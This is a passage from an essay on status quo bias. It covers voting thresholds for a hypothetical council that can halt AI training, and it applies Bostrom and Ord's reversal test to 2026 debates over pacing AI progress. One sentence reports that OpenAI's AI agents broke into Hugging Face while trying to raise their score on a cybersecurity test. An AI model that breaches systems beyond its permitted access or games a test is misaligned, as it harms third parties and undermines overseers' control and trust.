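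If the two thresholds add up to more than 16, some splits leave neither camp with enough votes to change anything, so whatever is already in place continues. Suppose that halting takes eight votes and restarting takes ten. If seven members want a halt and eight want training, training continues if it is running and stays off if it is not. In the example council, where the thresholds add up to exactly 16, the outcome depends only on the members' votes.

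### Veto players

Political scientists use a more general concept, the veto player, which *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Greece's parliament can change a law by itself, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and it makes no difference if the new player's preferences lie between those of the existing ones, because the new player will then accept any change that they all accept.

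Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, its governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. Once they moved to qualified majorities, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The governments adopted the new rule because they already wanted a single market, so the rule probably wasn't the only reason they succeeded.

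No member of the example council is a veto player, because a missing vote for deployment can always come from someone else. Six members who always vote together would be a veto player. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stable policy is good, and points out that people like it when they like the status quo. With AI, the status quo that a veto protects depends on what happens if the approvers don't agree. In the basic version of the chip scheme, the old rules stay in force until the approvers agree on new ones, so vetoes make the rules more stable. In the strictest version, the chips lock down without an agreement, so each additional approver makes it less certain that today's AI services will keep running.

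### When rational voters reject what would help them

A simple majority can also favour the status quo when voters don't know how a change will affect them. In *Resistance to Reform*, the economists Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) set out to explain why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make their countries richer. They call their result a status quo bias, but the voters in their argument are rational, look ahead, and care only about their average expected gain. The handicap comes from majority voting combined with the voters' uncertainty, so it is closer to a status quo advantage than to a mistake in the voters' reasoning.

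The best-known version of the example comes from a later survey, Rodrik's *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996). A country has 100 voters, and a proposed reform would give 51 of them five zlotys each and cost the other 49 one zloty each. The country would gain 255 − 49 = 206 zlotys. If all the voters knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

Now suppose that only 49 people know they will gain. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not who. Each of the 51 has an expected payoff of (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51, a loss of about 0.76 zlotys, so they all vote against the reform and it fails. If an autocrat imposed it anyway, the 49 and the two other winners would vote to keep it, a majority of 51.

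The 1991 paper uses different numbers, in which 60% of voters would gain 0.2 each and 40% would lose 0.2 each, but only 40% of voters know that they will gain. The other 60% don't know whether they will gain or lose. They include the 20% of all voters who will gain and the 40% who will lose, so each of them expects to lose 0.067 and votes no.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30% of voters would gain 0.3 each and 70% would lose 0.067 each, but only 10% know that they will gain. The others each have an expected gain of 0.015, so everyone votes yes, and most of them regret it. The advantage for the status quo appears at the next vote. Once the country has tried the bad reform, the losers know who they are and can repeal it. When voters turn down a good reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so they turn it down again.

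The council could have the same problem with a new model. Suppose each member represents a country and votes for its interests. Ten countries would gain 2 each from deployment and the other five would lose 3 each, for a total gain of 5. Five members already know that their countries will gain, perhaps because they host the companies that will sell the model. The other ten know only that half of them will gain and half will lose, so each expects (2 − 3) / 2, a loss of 0.5, and votes against. Deployment gets five votes, but it would get the ten it needs if every member knew whether their country would gain. Lowering the deployment threshold to a simple majority wouldn't help, because five votes would still be too few.

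A halt can fail for the same reason. If training is under way, halting it is the reform, and members who cannot tell whether their countries would catch up or fall behind during a halt may prefer to let training continue. The uncertainty favours the status quo, whether that is training or a halt.

Promising to compensate the losers may not be enough to get a good proposal passed. Rodrik points out that once a reform is in place, a majority will support it with or without the payments, so those who fear losing have little reason to believe the promise. In the council's case, the ten winning countries could promise to share the profits, then break the promise once they have deployed the model. The promise would be more believable if they paid before the vote.

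Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias against reform doesn't follow in the trade model that Fernandez and Rodrik built to support their examples. In that model, workers can pay to move into the industry that gains from freer trade. Some of those who move would have voted against the reform had they known what moving would cost them. Once they have moved, they want to keep the reform because the money is already spent. Ciccone adds that if voters know only how many people will gain and lose, and nothing about themselves, they support exactly those reforms whose total benefits exceed their total costs.

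In the council example, if none of the fifteen members knew anything about their own country's fate, each would expect a gain of 5 / 15, or about 0.33, and deployment would pass unanimously. It would also pass if every member knew. It fails when a few members are sure of their gains and the rest don't know how their countries will fare. The way to fix this is to give members more information, for example from a limited trial in several countries. But a trial or a repeal helps only if the council can withdraw the model afterwards, as Fernandez and Rodrik assume in their repeal vote.

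### Is a tilted rule unfair?

In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to rules that favour one side, even when they work as intended. She argues that democrats count votes because they presume that each person's judgement is worth as much as anyone else's. A supermajority rule lets a smaller group's judgement prevail over a larger group's, which she considers an affront to the larger group's dignity. She calls the result a "generally unwarranted bias" towards some citizens' judgements, which in this reference's terms is a status quo advantage.

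One of her cases is British Columbia's 2005 referendum on changing its electoral system. A citizens' assembly of 160 people had spent most of a year studying the system and recommended a new one. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts and took 57.7% of the vote, but it failed because the government had required 60%. She also disputes the usual claim that high thresholds protect vulnerable minorities. American senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate, against civil rights laws.

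Her complaint also applies to the example council's halt threshold. Letting six members halt training is the same as requiring ten to continue, so six people's judgement can outweigh nine people's. But it is an odd complaint to make about an international council. Schwartzberg shows that supermajority rules began as an alternative to unanimity, among cardinals who could not all agree on a pope, and she notes that transnational bodies still use them to avoid ruinous disagreement. A ten-vote threshold gives the majority more power than the single-state veto in the chip scheme does.

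She also accepts a few exceptions, such as criminal juries. In the chapter *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), she credits Rousseau and Condorcet with the idea that a high threshold is useful where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as convicting an innocent person. Supporters of easy halts would say the same about AI, and we can calculate the trade-off they would be accepting. Suppose each member mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one 30% of the time and correctly recognises a dangerous one 70% of the time. A simple majority wrongly halts 5% of safe models and lets through 5% of dangerous ones. The six-vote rule halts 28% of safe models and lets through 0.4% of dangerous ones.

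If half of all models are dangerous, six is the best threshold when missing a danger is between about 13 and 69 times as bad as a needless halt. Seven is best when it is between about 2.3 and 13 times as bad, and eight when the two mistakes are about equally bad. If fewer models are dangerous, missing a danger must be even worse relative to a needless halt to justify six. These ranges partly answer another of Schwartzberg's objections to supermajorities: if 60%, why not 70%? Qvortrup and Trueblood, who defend supermajorities, reply that a threshold can depend on context without being arbitrary. For the council, the context is the error rates and how bad each mistake is, and people who disagree about those numbers will at least be disagreeing about AI.

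The law professor Adrian Vermeule mostly sides with Schwartzberg in his New Republic article *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*. He cites May's theorem, which shows that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule treats all voters equally and both options equally. He also points out that a high threshold helps minorities who are content with the present arrangement but makes it hard for other minorities to change it. Under the council's rule, a few countries that fear a new model can easily stop it, while a few that badly need the medicines it might help discover must find ten votes.

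Vermeule suggests getting any caution needed from checks and balances, which don't let a minority beat a majority so openly. A regulator that could refuse a model on its own authority would be one such check. But in Tsebelis's terms the regulator is another veto player, so it could favour one side about as much as a higher voting threshold would, though less visibly.

The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, is less convinced. He observes that clubs, companies and charities, which people join voluntarily, almost all use supermajority rules for some decisions. This shows that such rules are often useful, but members can leave a club whose rules they dislike, while no country can opt out of the effects of advanced AI. His better argument is that Schwartzberg herself accepts some protection for the status quo, so that people can plan their lives. She would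 provide it through "complex majoritarianism", for instance by requiring two majority votes some time apart, followed by ratification, to amend a constitution. Posner replies that this restores the status quo's advantage.

Requiring a second vote after a delay does bring back some of the bias against deployment. Suppose deployment needed two simple majority votes, six months apart, and each member was equally likely to vote either way each time. It would pass 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single majority vote and 15% for a single vote that needs ten. But if the members vote the same way both times, the second vote changes nothing. The delay stops a short-lived majority, whereas the ten-vote threshold can block nine members who have held the same view for years. For a council worried about rushed decisions, this seems to count in Schwartzberg's favour.

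*More on Supermajority Rules*, on the website Law & Liberty, argues more modestly that a rule that treats two options differently needs a justification, but that May's theorem doesn't show that none exists. People who tend to overeat, for example, can reasonably make it harder for themselves to start eating. On this view, people who propose a rule that makes halting easy must justify it to everyone else, but the fact that the rule isn't neutral doesn't settle whether they can.

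### Loss-averse voters under a neutral rule

So far the voters have been unbiased. *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) considers the opposite case, in which a simple majority decides and voters weigh losses more heavily than gains. Voters in the model choose the level of a policy, such as a ceiling on computing power. Raising the level brings more benefits and more costs, but voters give the added costs too much weight. Lowering it saves costs and gives up benefits, but voters give the lost benefits too much weight. Some voters still want a higher or lower level, but those in the middle prefer the level already in place.

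The status quo wins if the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, belongs to that middle group. It also survives small changes of opinion, and larger ones when loss aversion is stronger. Alesina and Passarelli stress that this needs no special procedure and should happen even in a small committee voting by simple majority.

A simplified version shows how loss aversion could change the council's vote. Of its fifteen members, five think the costs of training are more than twice its benefits, four think the costs are somewhat larger, four think the benefits are somewhat larger, and two think the benefits are more than twice the costs. Without loss aversion, nine members would vote for a halt. If everyone keeps the same estimates but counts losses double, the result depends on whether training is already running. If it is running, a halt means losing its benefits, so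 only the first five vote for it. If it is off, restarting means taking on its costs, so only the last two vote to restart and the other thirteen prefer the halt.

Under a simple majority, this council stays in whichever state it is already in, training or halted. Under its own rule, the low halt threshold partly offsets the members' attachment to the training run, though here the vote to halt still falls one short. Once training has stopped, the members' attachment to the halt and the high restart threshold both make a restart harder.

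Alesina and Passarelli also predict that a policy gains supporters just by being adopted. They mention the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Many polls at the time found more people against it than for it, but by January 2017 a majority was in favour. This fits their model, but people could also have come to support the law because they had learned how it worked. Alesina and Passarelli derive their results from assumptions and leave the testing to others.

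They predict that voters who expect to live with a new policy for longer will be more willing to change, because they can spread the pain of changing over more years. If the same holds for officials, council members with long terms might be less attached to the status quo than members who will soon leave.

### What does not follow

A rule that favours one side doesn't show that its designers were biased. Gould and Rablen have made perhaps the most careful attempt to infer bias from a rule. They studied the qualified majority rule that EU leaders agreed on in 2007, under which a motion needs the support of 55% of member states, which must either represent 65% of the population or face no more than three opponents. This gives governments much more power to block than to act. Gould and Rablen treated the rule as the result of a bargain between the leaders, and calculated that the leaders must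 have weighed losses 4.4 times as heavily as gains to accept it. In most studies, ordinary people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

That figure depends on their model of the bargaining. A leader who expected bad motions to do several times more harm than good ones did good could want the same rule without being loss averse. Axel Moberg, a Swedish delegate to earlier talks on EU voting rules, gives a better reason to suspect the leaders of bias. He recalled that member states were mainly concerned with being able to block decisions. That is evidence about the people, although wanting to be able to block decisions can be sensible. Similarly, the example council's designers may have picked six votes because change made them uneasy, or because they thought that missing a danger was twenty times as bad as a needless halt.

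Bias among voters does not show that a rule is bad either. Suppose each council member would vote to halt a training run with probability 0.5 on the evidence alone, but reluctance to interrupt the run lowers this to 0.4. Unbiased members deciding by simple majority would halt training half the time. The biased members would halt it 21% of the time under a simple majority and 60% of the time under the six-vote rule, so the six-vote rule comes closer to the unbiased result. If the members were instead biased towards a halt, and the probability rose to 0.6, they would halt training 79% of the time under a simple majority and 97% of the time under the six-vote rule. A critic therefore has to find out which way the members lean before blaming the threshold.

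## Learn the reversal test and its limits

A critic can put Nebel's question to a council's members to learn which way they lean, but their answers are only as reliable as their knowledge of their own motives. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test depends less on that knowledge because it requires people to give reasons.

### Raising and lowering intelligence

Bostrom and Ord developed the test for arguments about human enhancement. They imagine a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, such as genetic engineering, and consider only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They leave aside moral rules that might forbid the procedure whatever its results. Nobody can rigorously work out the long-term consequences or be certain how to value them, so people judge partly by intuition, which bias can distort without their noticing.

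Opponents of raising intelligence have predicted that cleverer people would get bored sooner, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Some doubt there would be any benefit, since if every child gained equally, none would get ahead of the others. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would be good to lower intelligence by some safe method. Most opponents would probably say no. They would then believe that the present average is better than one slightly higher or slightly lower, which is odd to believe without a reason.

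The general form of the test applies to any quantity that somebody proposes to change. People who think that both raising and lowering it would have bad overall consequences must explain why changing it could not improve things. If they don't, Bostrom and Ord conclude, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

Some people pass the reversal test at once because they would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should stay open to what they did not choose. Bostrom and Ord read him as wanting parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so his view may pass. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, was in a weaker position. In *Beyond Therapy*, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people already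 lived too long. It then said it would not favour shorter lives, though it did not consider the present lifespan ideal either. Bostrom and Ord think anyone who rejects both directions, as the council seemed to, should give readers an argument for doing so.

### Why the present value is rarely the best one

A local optimum is a value better than those just above and below it, though some distant value may be better still. When a quantity can take many values, usually few are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

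The blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the test with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. If people oppose both raising it to 70 and lowering it to 50, they should be able to say why 60 is right. For a rough estimate of how likely 60 is to be better than the alternatives, suppose that the best limit is equally likely to be any speed from 30 to 90, and that a limit does more harm the further it is from the best one, in either direction. Then 60 beats both 50 and 70 only if the best limit is between 55 and 65, which has a one in six chance. It beats both 58 and 62 only if the best limit is between 59 and 61, which has a one in thirty chance.

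With larger steps, the coincidence mostly disappears. On the same assumptions, 60 beats both 30 and 90 half the time, so someone who rejects both has little to explain. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows anything about what the best speed is. If engineers had been adjusting the limit for decades using accident records, the best speed would probably be close to 60, and rejecting both changes would be reasonable.

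### Four explanations, and the replies

An opponent of enhancement can argue that evolution has already adjusted intelligence in much this way. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument about the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have eliminated a worse ratio. They reject it for intelligence. Our ancestors had no use for reading or mathematics. A larger brain needed food that was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some improvements may have required several mutations that never happened together. Even a perfect adaptation would only have maximised the number of descendants, and traits that help people reproduce, such as a capacity for cruelty, can make lives much worse.

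Making a change can also take more money or effort than the result is worth. The United States would probably be better off with metric units, but the conversion might be so expensive that keeping the old ones is sensible. Someone can give this reason without claiming that the present value is the best. If children were made more intelligent, schools might need new curricula, and some parents might struggle to raise children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord answer that these difficulties would arise only once, while the benefits would be permanent. They add that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that the clever children of ordinary parents would not have been better off with less talent. But they admit that anyone weighing the difficulties against the benefits will end up relying on intuition, where status quo bias could return.

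The third explanation is risk. An opponent may think the possible loss from raising intelligence is much larger than the possible gain. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty by itself favours neither side, since the results could also be better than expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to ours. Its members could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Refusing enhancement is also risky, because cleverer people might be better at stopping pandemics and other disasters.

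In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) finds the tribe example unpersuasive. He accepts that the tribe's enhanced members would live longer but sees no good reason to think they would be happier, and he cites evidence that people in pre-industrial cultures with uncomplicated lives are at least as happy as people in industrial societies. Happiness may not be all that matters, but the tribe's choice is less obvious than Bostrom and Ord suggest.

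The last explanation comes from person-affecting ethics. On this view, we ought to benefit people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general duty to create people whose lives would be better, so the good lives of enhanced children would be no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord point out that even people who hold this view would think it a bad idea to select embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. The reasons against doing that may also be reasons to select for higher intelligence. For example, people alive today would benefit from a younger generation better at curing diseases and looking after them in old age.

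The reply is simpler for adults who might enhance themselves, since nobody thinks it wise to eat lead paint to become less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord grant that a very large enhancement, which might turn an adult into a different person, is harder to defend on a person-affecting view. They add that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think growing up is bad for them.

Nebel mentions another good reason for keeping the status quo, which is the effort of reconsidering it. He always cycles to a given place by the same route, even though it may not be the shortest or most pleasant, because working out a new one every time would be tiring. This is a good reason in small, repeated choices, but it would be a poor one in a single decision affecting a whole population.

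### The poisoned water

To deal with transition costs and person-affecting ethics in particular, Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test. They tell a story in which a chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it causes mild brain damage. Fortunately, scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will gradually recover from its effects. If they do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning, because the therapy is permanent. With invented scores, the story looks like this:

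| Situation | Average intelligence |
|---|---|
| Before the poison | 100 |
| Poison in the water, no therapy | 95 |
| Poison in the water, with therapy | 100 |
| Poison gone, therapy still working | 105 |
| Therapy given although there was never any poison | 105 |

The critic first asks whether people should have taken the therapy when the poison came. Nearly everyone says yes. The critic then asks whether, once the poison has gone, they should bring the average back down to 100, for example by adding more poison to the water. Nearly everyone says no. A population that leaves the water alone ends up at 105, the same average it would have if it had taken the therapy without any poisoning. According to Bostrom and Ord, anyone who gives these two answers has a strong reason, at least at first sight, to favour enhancement today.

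The two answers rest on different meanings of "status quo". When the poison arrives, people act to protect the present level of intelligence. When it disappears, they favor whatever will happen if nobody acts, even though the level then rises. Philosophical Disquisitions calls these the average value conception (the current state) and the default position conception (the current course). An opponent of enhancement who switches from one meaning to the other has accepted an average of 105 in the story while rejecting it in real life.

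Bostrom and Ord claim that the double test already accounts for all four explanations. A population at 105 would need new curricula whichever way it got there, so anyone who decides against lowering the average has already accepted that cost. The same goes for doubts about what a cleverer society would be like. They also consider the objection that enhancing people directly might lead to further enhancement. In reply, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at what point in the series people should refuse the therapy, or keep the brain damage to prevent the next rise.

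One difference between the story and the original proposal is that by the time people decide whether to go back to 100, they have already paid for the therapy. Suppose it costs 8 units per person, avoiding the fall from 100 to 95 is worth 12, and rising from 100 to 105 is worth 4. A sensible person would pay 8 to avoid losing 12, and would keep the extra 4 once the poison had gone. If there had never been any poison, the same person would refuse to pay 8 for a gain of 4. This person gives both of the expected answers in the story and still rejects enhancement, without showing any bias. Loss aversion might explain the gap between 12 and 4, but the gap could also arise because each extra amount of many good things is worth less than the last.

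The problem doesn't arise in Bostrom and Ord's case, where the therapy is cheap, but people disagree about the costs of most real proposals. Christian Weidemann made a related objection in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009). He accepts that the double test is sometimes useful but argues that it can confuse matters, because the practical question about enhancement may be precisely whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

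People in the story have also lived with the therapy for many years by the time the poison disappears. They know far more about its side effects than anyone deciding today could, so they are willing to keep it partly because of that evidence.

People may refuse to add the poison because of another bias, the reluctance to act that Ritov and Baron found, and poisoning a reservoir is repellent anyway. A fairer version would use a therapy that wears off unless people renew it every year. Once the poison had gone, doing nothing would return them to 100, and continuing the yearly dose would take them to 105. Anyone who would renew it does prefer the higher level. I expect fewer people would give the answer that Bostrom and Ord need in this version, though probably still many.

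In 2016, Clarke noted that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double test in a published article or book, although many had used the simple one.

### Which objections succeed

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complains that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. He argues that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, while in the case of enhancement, people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future have to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists demanding a place for their doctrine because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. Clarke rejects the comparison, replying that creationists want equal treatment for a theory that has overwhelming evidence against it, and that there seems to be no similar body of evidence for opposing enhancement.

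Clarke is right about creationism, but a milder form of the complaint still holds. Nobody should have to justify rejecting every imaginable change. Philosophical Disquisitions assumes that the people proposing a change have offered some reason for it before the burden shifts. That requirement is sensible, but Bostrom and Ord's wording of the test leaves it out.

Nordmann also accuses them of a false choice, in which people either believe that human nature cannot be improved or endorse enhancement. This objection fails against the simple test, because a person can reject changes in both directions on grounds of cost or risk without thinking that the present value is the best. He also worries more broadly that ethicists waste their attention on improbable futures, but one of his examples, human-level artificial intelligence by 2050, no longer looks so improbable. Even when a technology is unlikely,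 people's reasons for rejecting it can be good or bad.

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. As worded, the test requires a person who rejects one increase and one decrease to explain why no change to the quantity could improve things. But someone who opposes changing a speed limit to either 50 or 70 miles per hour may have nothing against 62. It would be fairer to require an explanation only for the two changes the person rejected.

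It is also unclear how good the explanation has to be. Nearly everyone passes if any plausible reason is enough, but nobody can pass if they must prove that the present value is best, since Bostrom and Ord themselves say that there is no rigorous way to establish long-term consequences. The most defensible standard is probably that a reason against a change must be about as strong as the reason for it.

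People also disagree about what the test detects. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, whereas Nebel thinks it can be rational and presents the test as a fallible guide to the irrational kind. Clarke regards this as a redescription of the test. On any of these accounts, the test is better at finding missing reasons than at finding motives. Someone who prefers the present out of habit and later thinks of an excellent reason for it passes the reversal test but fails Nebel's question. An unbiased person who is bad at explaining things may fail the test but pass Nebel's question.

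Clarke also argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook. He sees similarities between many of them and supporters of the precautionary principle. Under most versions of that principle, regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He distinguishes the harm that successful enhancement might do from the harm that an attempt might do if it backfired, and he has not seen any opponent draw this distinction explicitly.

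Opponents could use that distinction. An attempt to lower intelligence could backfire just as an attempt to raise it could, so the danger of a botched attempt is a reason to reject both, wherever the optimum lies. Bostrom and Ord's point about unexpected benefits does not fully answer this objection, because a botched treatment rarely does patients unexpected good. They rule out the danger in their own case by assuming that the therapy is safe, but few real proposals come with such a guarantee.

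Clarke's remaining claim, that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, seems to me the strongest. Bostrom and Ord already limit the test to continuous quantities. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, objects that they treat very different things as points on one scale, and Nordmann objects to treating a human being as a set of quantities to optimise separately. Bostrom and Ord have a partial answer, that intelligence need not be a single thing and that the test would work as well for memory or verbal fluency. They have no such answer for yes-or-no choices. A republic considering a monarchy cannot move further from having one, so there is no opposite change to ask about.

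Birch also points out that raising and lowering intelligence could be bad for different reasons. Enhancement might threaten equality, while deliberately damaging people's minds would be unjust. He thinks the test conflates the two because both outcomes are bad. It doesn't, because anyone who gives two different reasons has begun to explain why both changes are bad. They still have to show that each harm outweighs the benefits of a small change from today's level, which is sometimes easy. Bostrom and Ord concede that if a person has average welfare, making them either more or less clever increases inequality, so the present level is a local optimum for equality.

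They also accept that the test sometimes favours leaving things alone. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to make up for it. The test also seems to change fewer minds about economic policy, perhaps because people have more experience of changing taxes than of changing human nature.

Birch's stronger objection is that the test treats the present as static, when societies change all the time. A critic who applies the test to a quantity that is already rising, such as the capability of AI systems, has to say which status quo the test starts from.

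### Conditions for using the test

- The quantity can go up or down in small steps, and the two proposed changes are about the same size.
- Someone has given a reason for the change, so the person who rejects it has something to answer.
- Nobody has spent years adjusting the value with good feedback on the results. If somebody has, the present value may well be close to the best.
- The disagreement is about consequences. A person who thinks the change violates someone's rights can reject it without saying anything about optima.
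- If the value is moving by itself, the critic says whether "no change" means the present level or the present trend.
- For the double test, the intervention is cheap, people already know that it is safe, and nobody has to do anything repellent to reverse it.
- The critic is willing to accept a good answer. A person who cannot give one may be biased, or may need more time to think.

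## Run the reversal test on proposals for easy AI halts

The dispute over easy halts involves three quantities that can rise or fall in small steps: the pace of AI progress, the most capable system a rule permits, and the number of votes needed to stop training. A critic can ask the reversal question about each, but different people have to answer it. The question about pace is for people who like the current course, the one about the capability ceiling is for people who like the current state, and the one about votes is usually for people who think a simple majority is the natural threshold.

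People who would roll AI back or speed it up don't have to justify the status quo under the reversal test, because they don't favour it, but either group may still be badly wrong about AI.

### The pace of progress

In September 2023, forecasters, researchers and campaigners who all thought AI dangerous published essays for and against a pause. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, describes a No Pause camp whose members think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is going well, and that a pause would disrupt it or hand the lead to China. On this view, "maybe we should stick with the current rate of progress". Anyone who agrees, and who thinks faster progress would also be worse, has to explain why the rate that competition and chip supply happened to produce is the right one.

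Nora Belrose, who made the case for this camp, predicted that a pause would drive some labs underground and send the least careful researchers to countries that had not joined. She also expected those countries to invest heavily to leap ahead, and the question of when to lift the pause to turn into a culture war. These predictions are about a ban on training that only some governments impose. If progress slowed by a tenth because electricity became more expensive everywhere, no lab would have a reason to hide. Belrose gives good reasons to oppose one way of slowing AI, but they don't settle whether a slightly slower pace would be better.

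Two other arguments in the debate do concern the pace. Belrose thinks that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, because theory from before such models existed led the field into dead ends. Astral Codex Ten adds that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults while systems are still fairly simple. Together these arguments explain why a moderate pace might be better than a much slower or much faster one, which is the kind of reason the reversal test requires. But neither shows that slowing progress by a tenth would do harm, since researchers would still get new models to study and would have longer to study each one.

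The debate's best-known objection, compute overhang, has the same gap. Chips keep improving during a pause, so labs can train much bigger models when it ends. If the computing power a lab can afford doubles every year, its first model after a two-year pause could use four times as much as its last. A law that let training runs grow by 30% a year would avoid that jump while it lasted. After five years, though, labs could afford more than eight times what the law allowed, so a sudden repeal would cause an even bigger jump. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to stopping and restarting, and to any slowdown that might end abruptly, but not to a steady slower pace.

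The 2026 LessWrong post *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* avoids the problem by never ending the slowdown early. It proposes holding AI progress to between a tenth and a fifth of its 2025 pace until developers build superintelligence, so its author plainly has no attachment to the present pace.

The pace of AI development has also changed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so is well placed to know, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Anyone who defended the current rate in 2023 and still does today has defended two different rates. If the first was right, the second should be too fast, unless the best rate rose along with the actual one. It may have, because safety researchers also use AI. If their work has sped up as much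 as everyone else's, the balance between safety work and other AI work is unchanged. That would be a proper defense of today's rate, and the two sides could check whether it is true.

Amodei changed his mind and explains why. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so he wants to gain an extra year or two, and he expects that "progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics can fairly ask how he would choose a speed between today's and zero, but the reversal test doesn't apply to him because he already rejects the present speed.

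Others are on his side. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao likened the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after the company's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

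On the other side, Donald Trump repeated in September that whoever wins AI wins everything, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026), a Chinese news report that describes him as seeing faster development as a source of jobs and an advantage over China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms for company leaders as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Pressing ahead could mean keeping today's pace, so a critic should ask whether the president wants a faster one. If he does, he passes the reversal test. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He also passes, because he would change the present pace in order to go further later.

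The best practical argument for keeping the current pace of AI development is that slowing down could hurt financial markets. After the heads of several labs called for slower development on 12 September, shares in the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 4%, and shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by 13%, 凤凰网 reports. An analyst at the investment bank Evercore warned that real cuts in research and capital spending would shock financial markets. This is a one-off cost of changing course, like the cost of switching to the metric system. It could justify slowing down gradually instead of suddenly, but it doesn't explain why faster progress would be worse.

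There is also little reason to presume that the market gets the pace right. Gans (2024) points out that economists who study innovation usually worry that it is too slow for society's good, while people who call for a pause worry that AI is moving too fast. Inventors keep only part of the value they create, which slows innovation, and bear only part of the harm they cause, which speeds it up. These two effects would cancel out only by luck. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, says that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, so the pace may be one that nobody chose.

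Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours. This is evidence that even the people racing think the race is too fast, though they have other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning. He calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" but does not trust those leading it to set the limits. An analyst cited by 凤凰网 would believe the slowdown was sincere if Anthropic postponed its stock market listing or spent six months without training a new base model.

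AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* says that people worried about extinction from AI long dismissed the idea of actively slowing it, while "don't actively speed up AI progress" was popular. Many of them may have thought slowing AI desirable but impossible, which only looks like a preference for the present pace. This is easy to check by asking whether they would accept a slower pace if it required no sacrifice and somebody else arranged it. Those who say yes pass the reversal test.

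### The capability ceiling

Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a pause would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Anyone who wants to set the limit at exactly the current level of AI needs to explain whether last year's level would be better and, if not, why today's is right. Someone who wanted to freeze AI at GPT-4's level in 2023 and now wants to freeze it at the level of today's much stronger models has raised their limit as the technology advanced.

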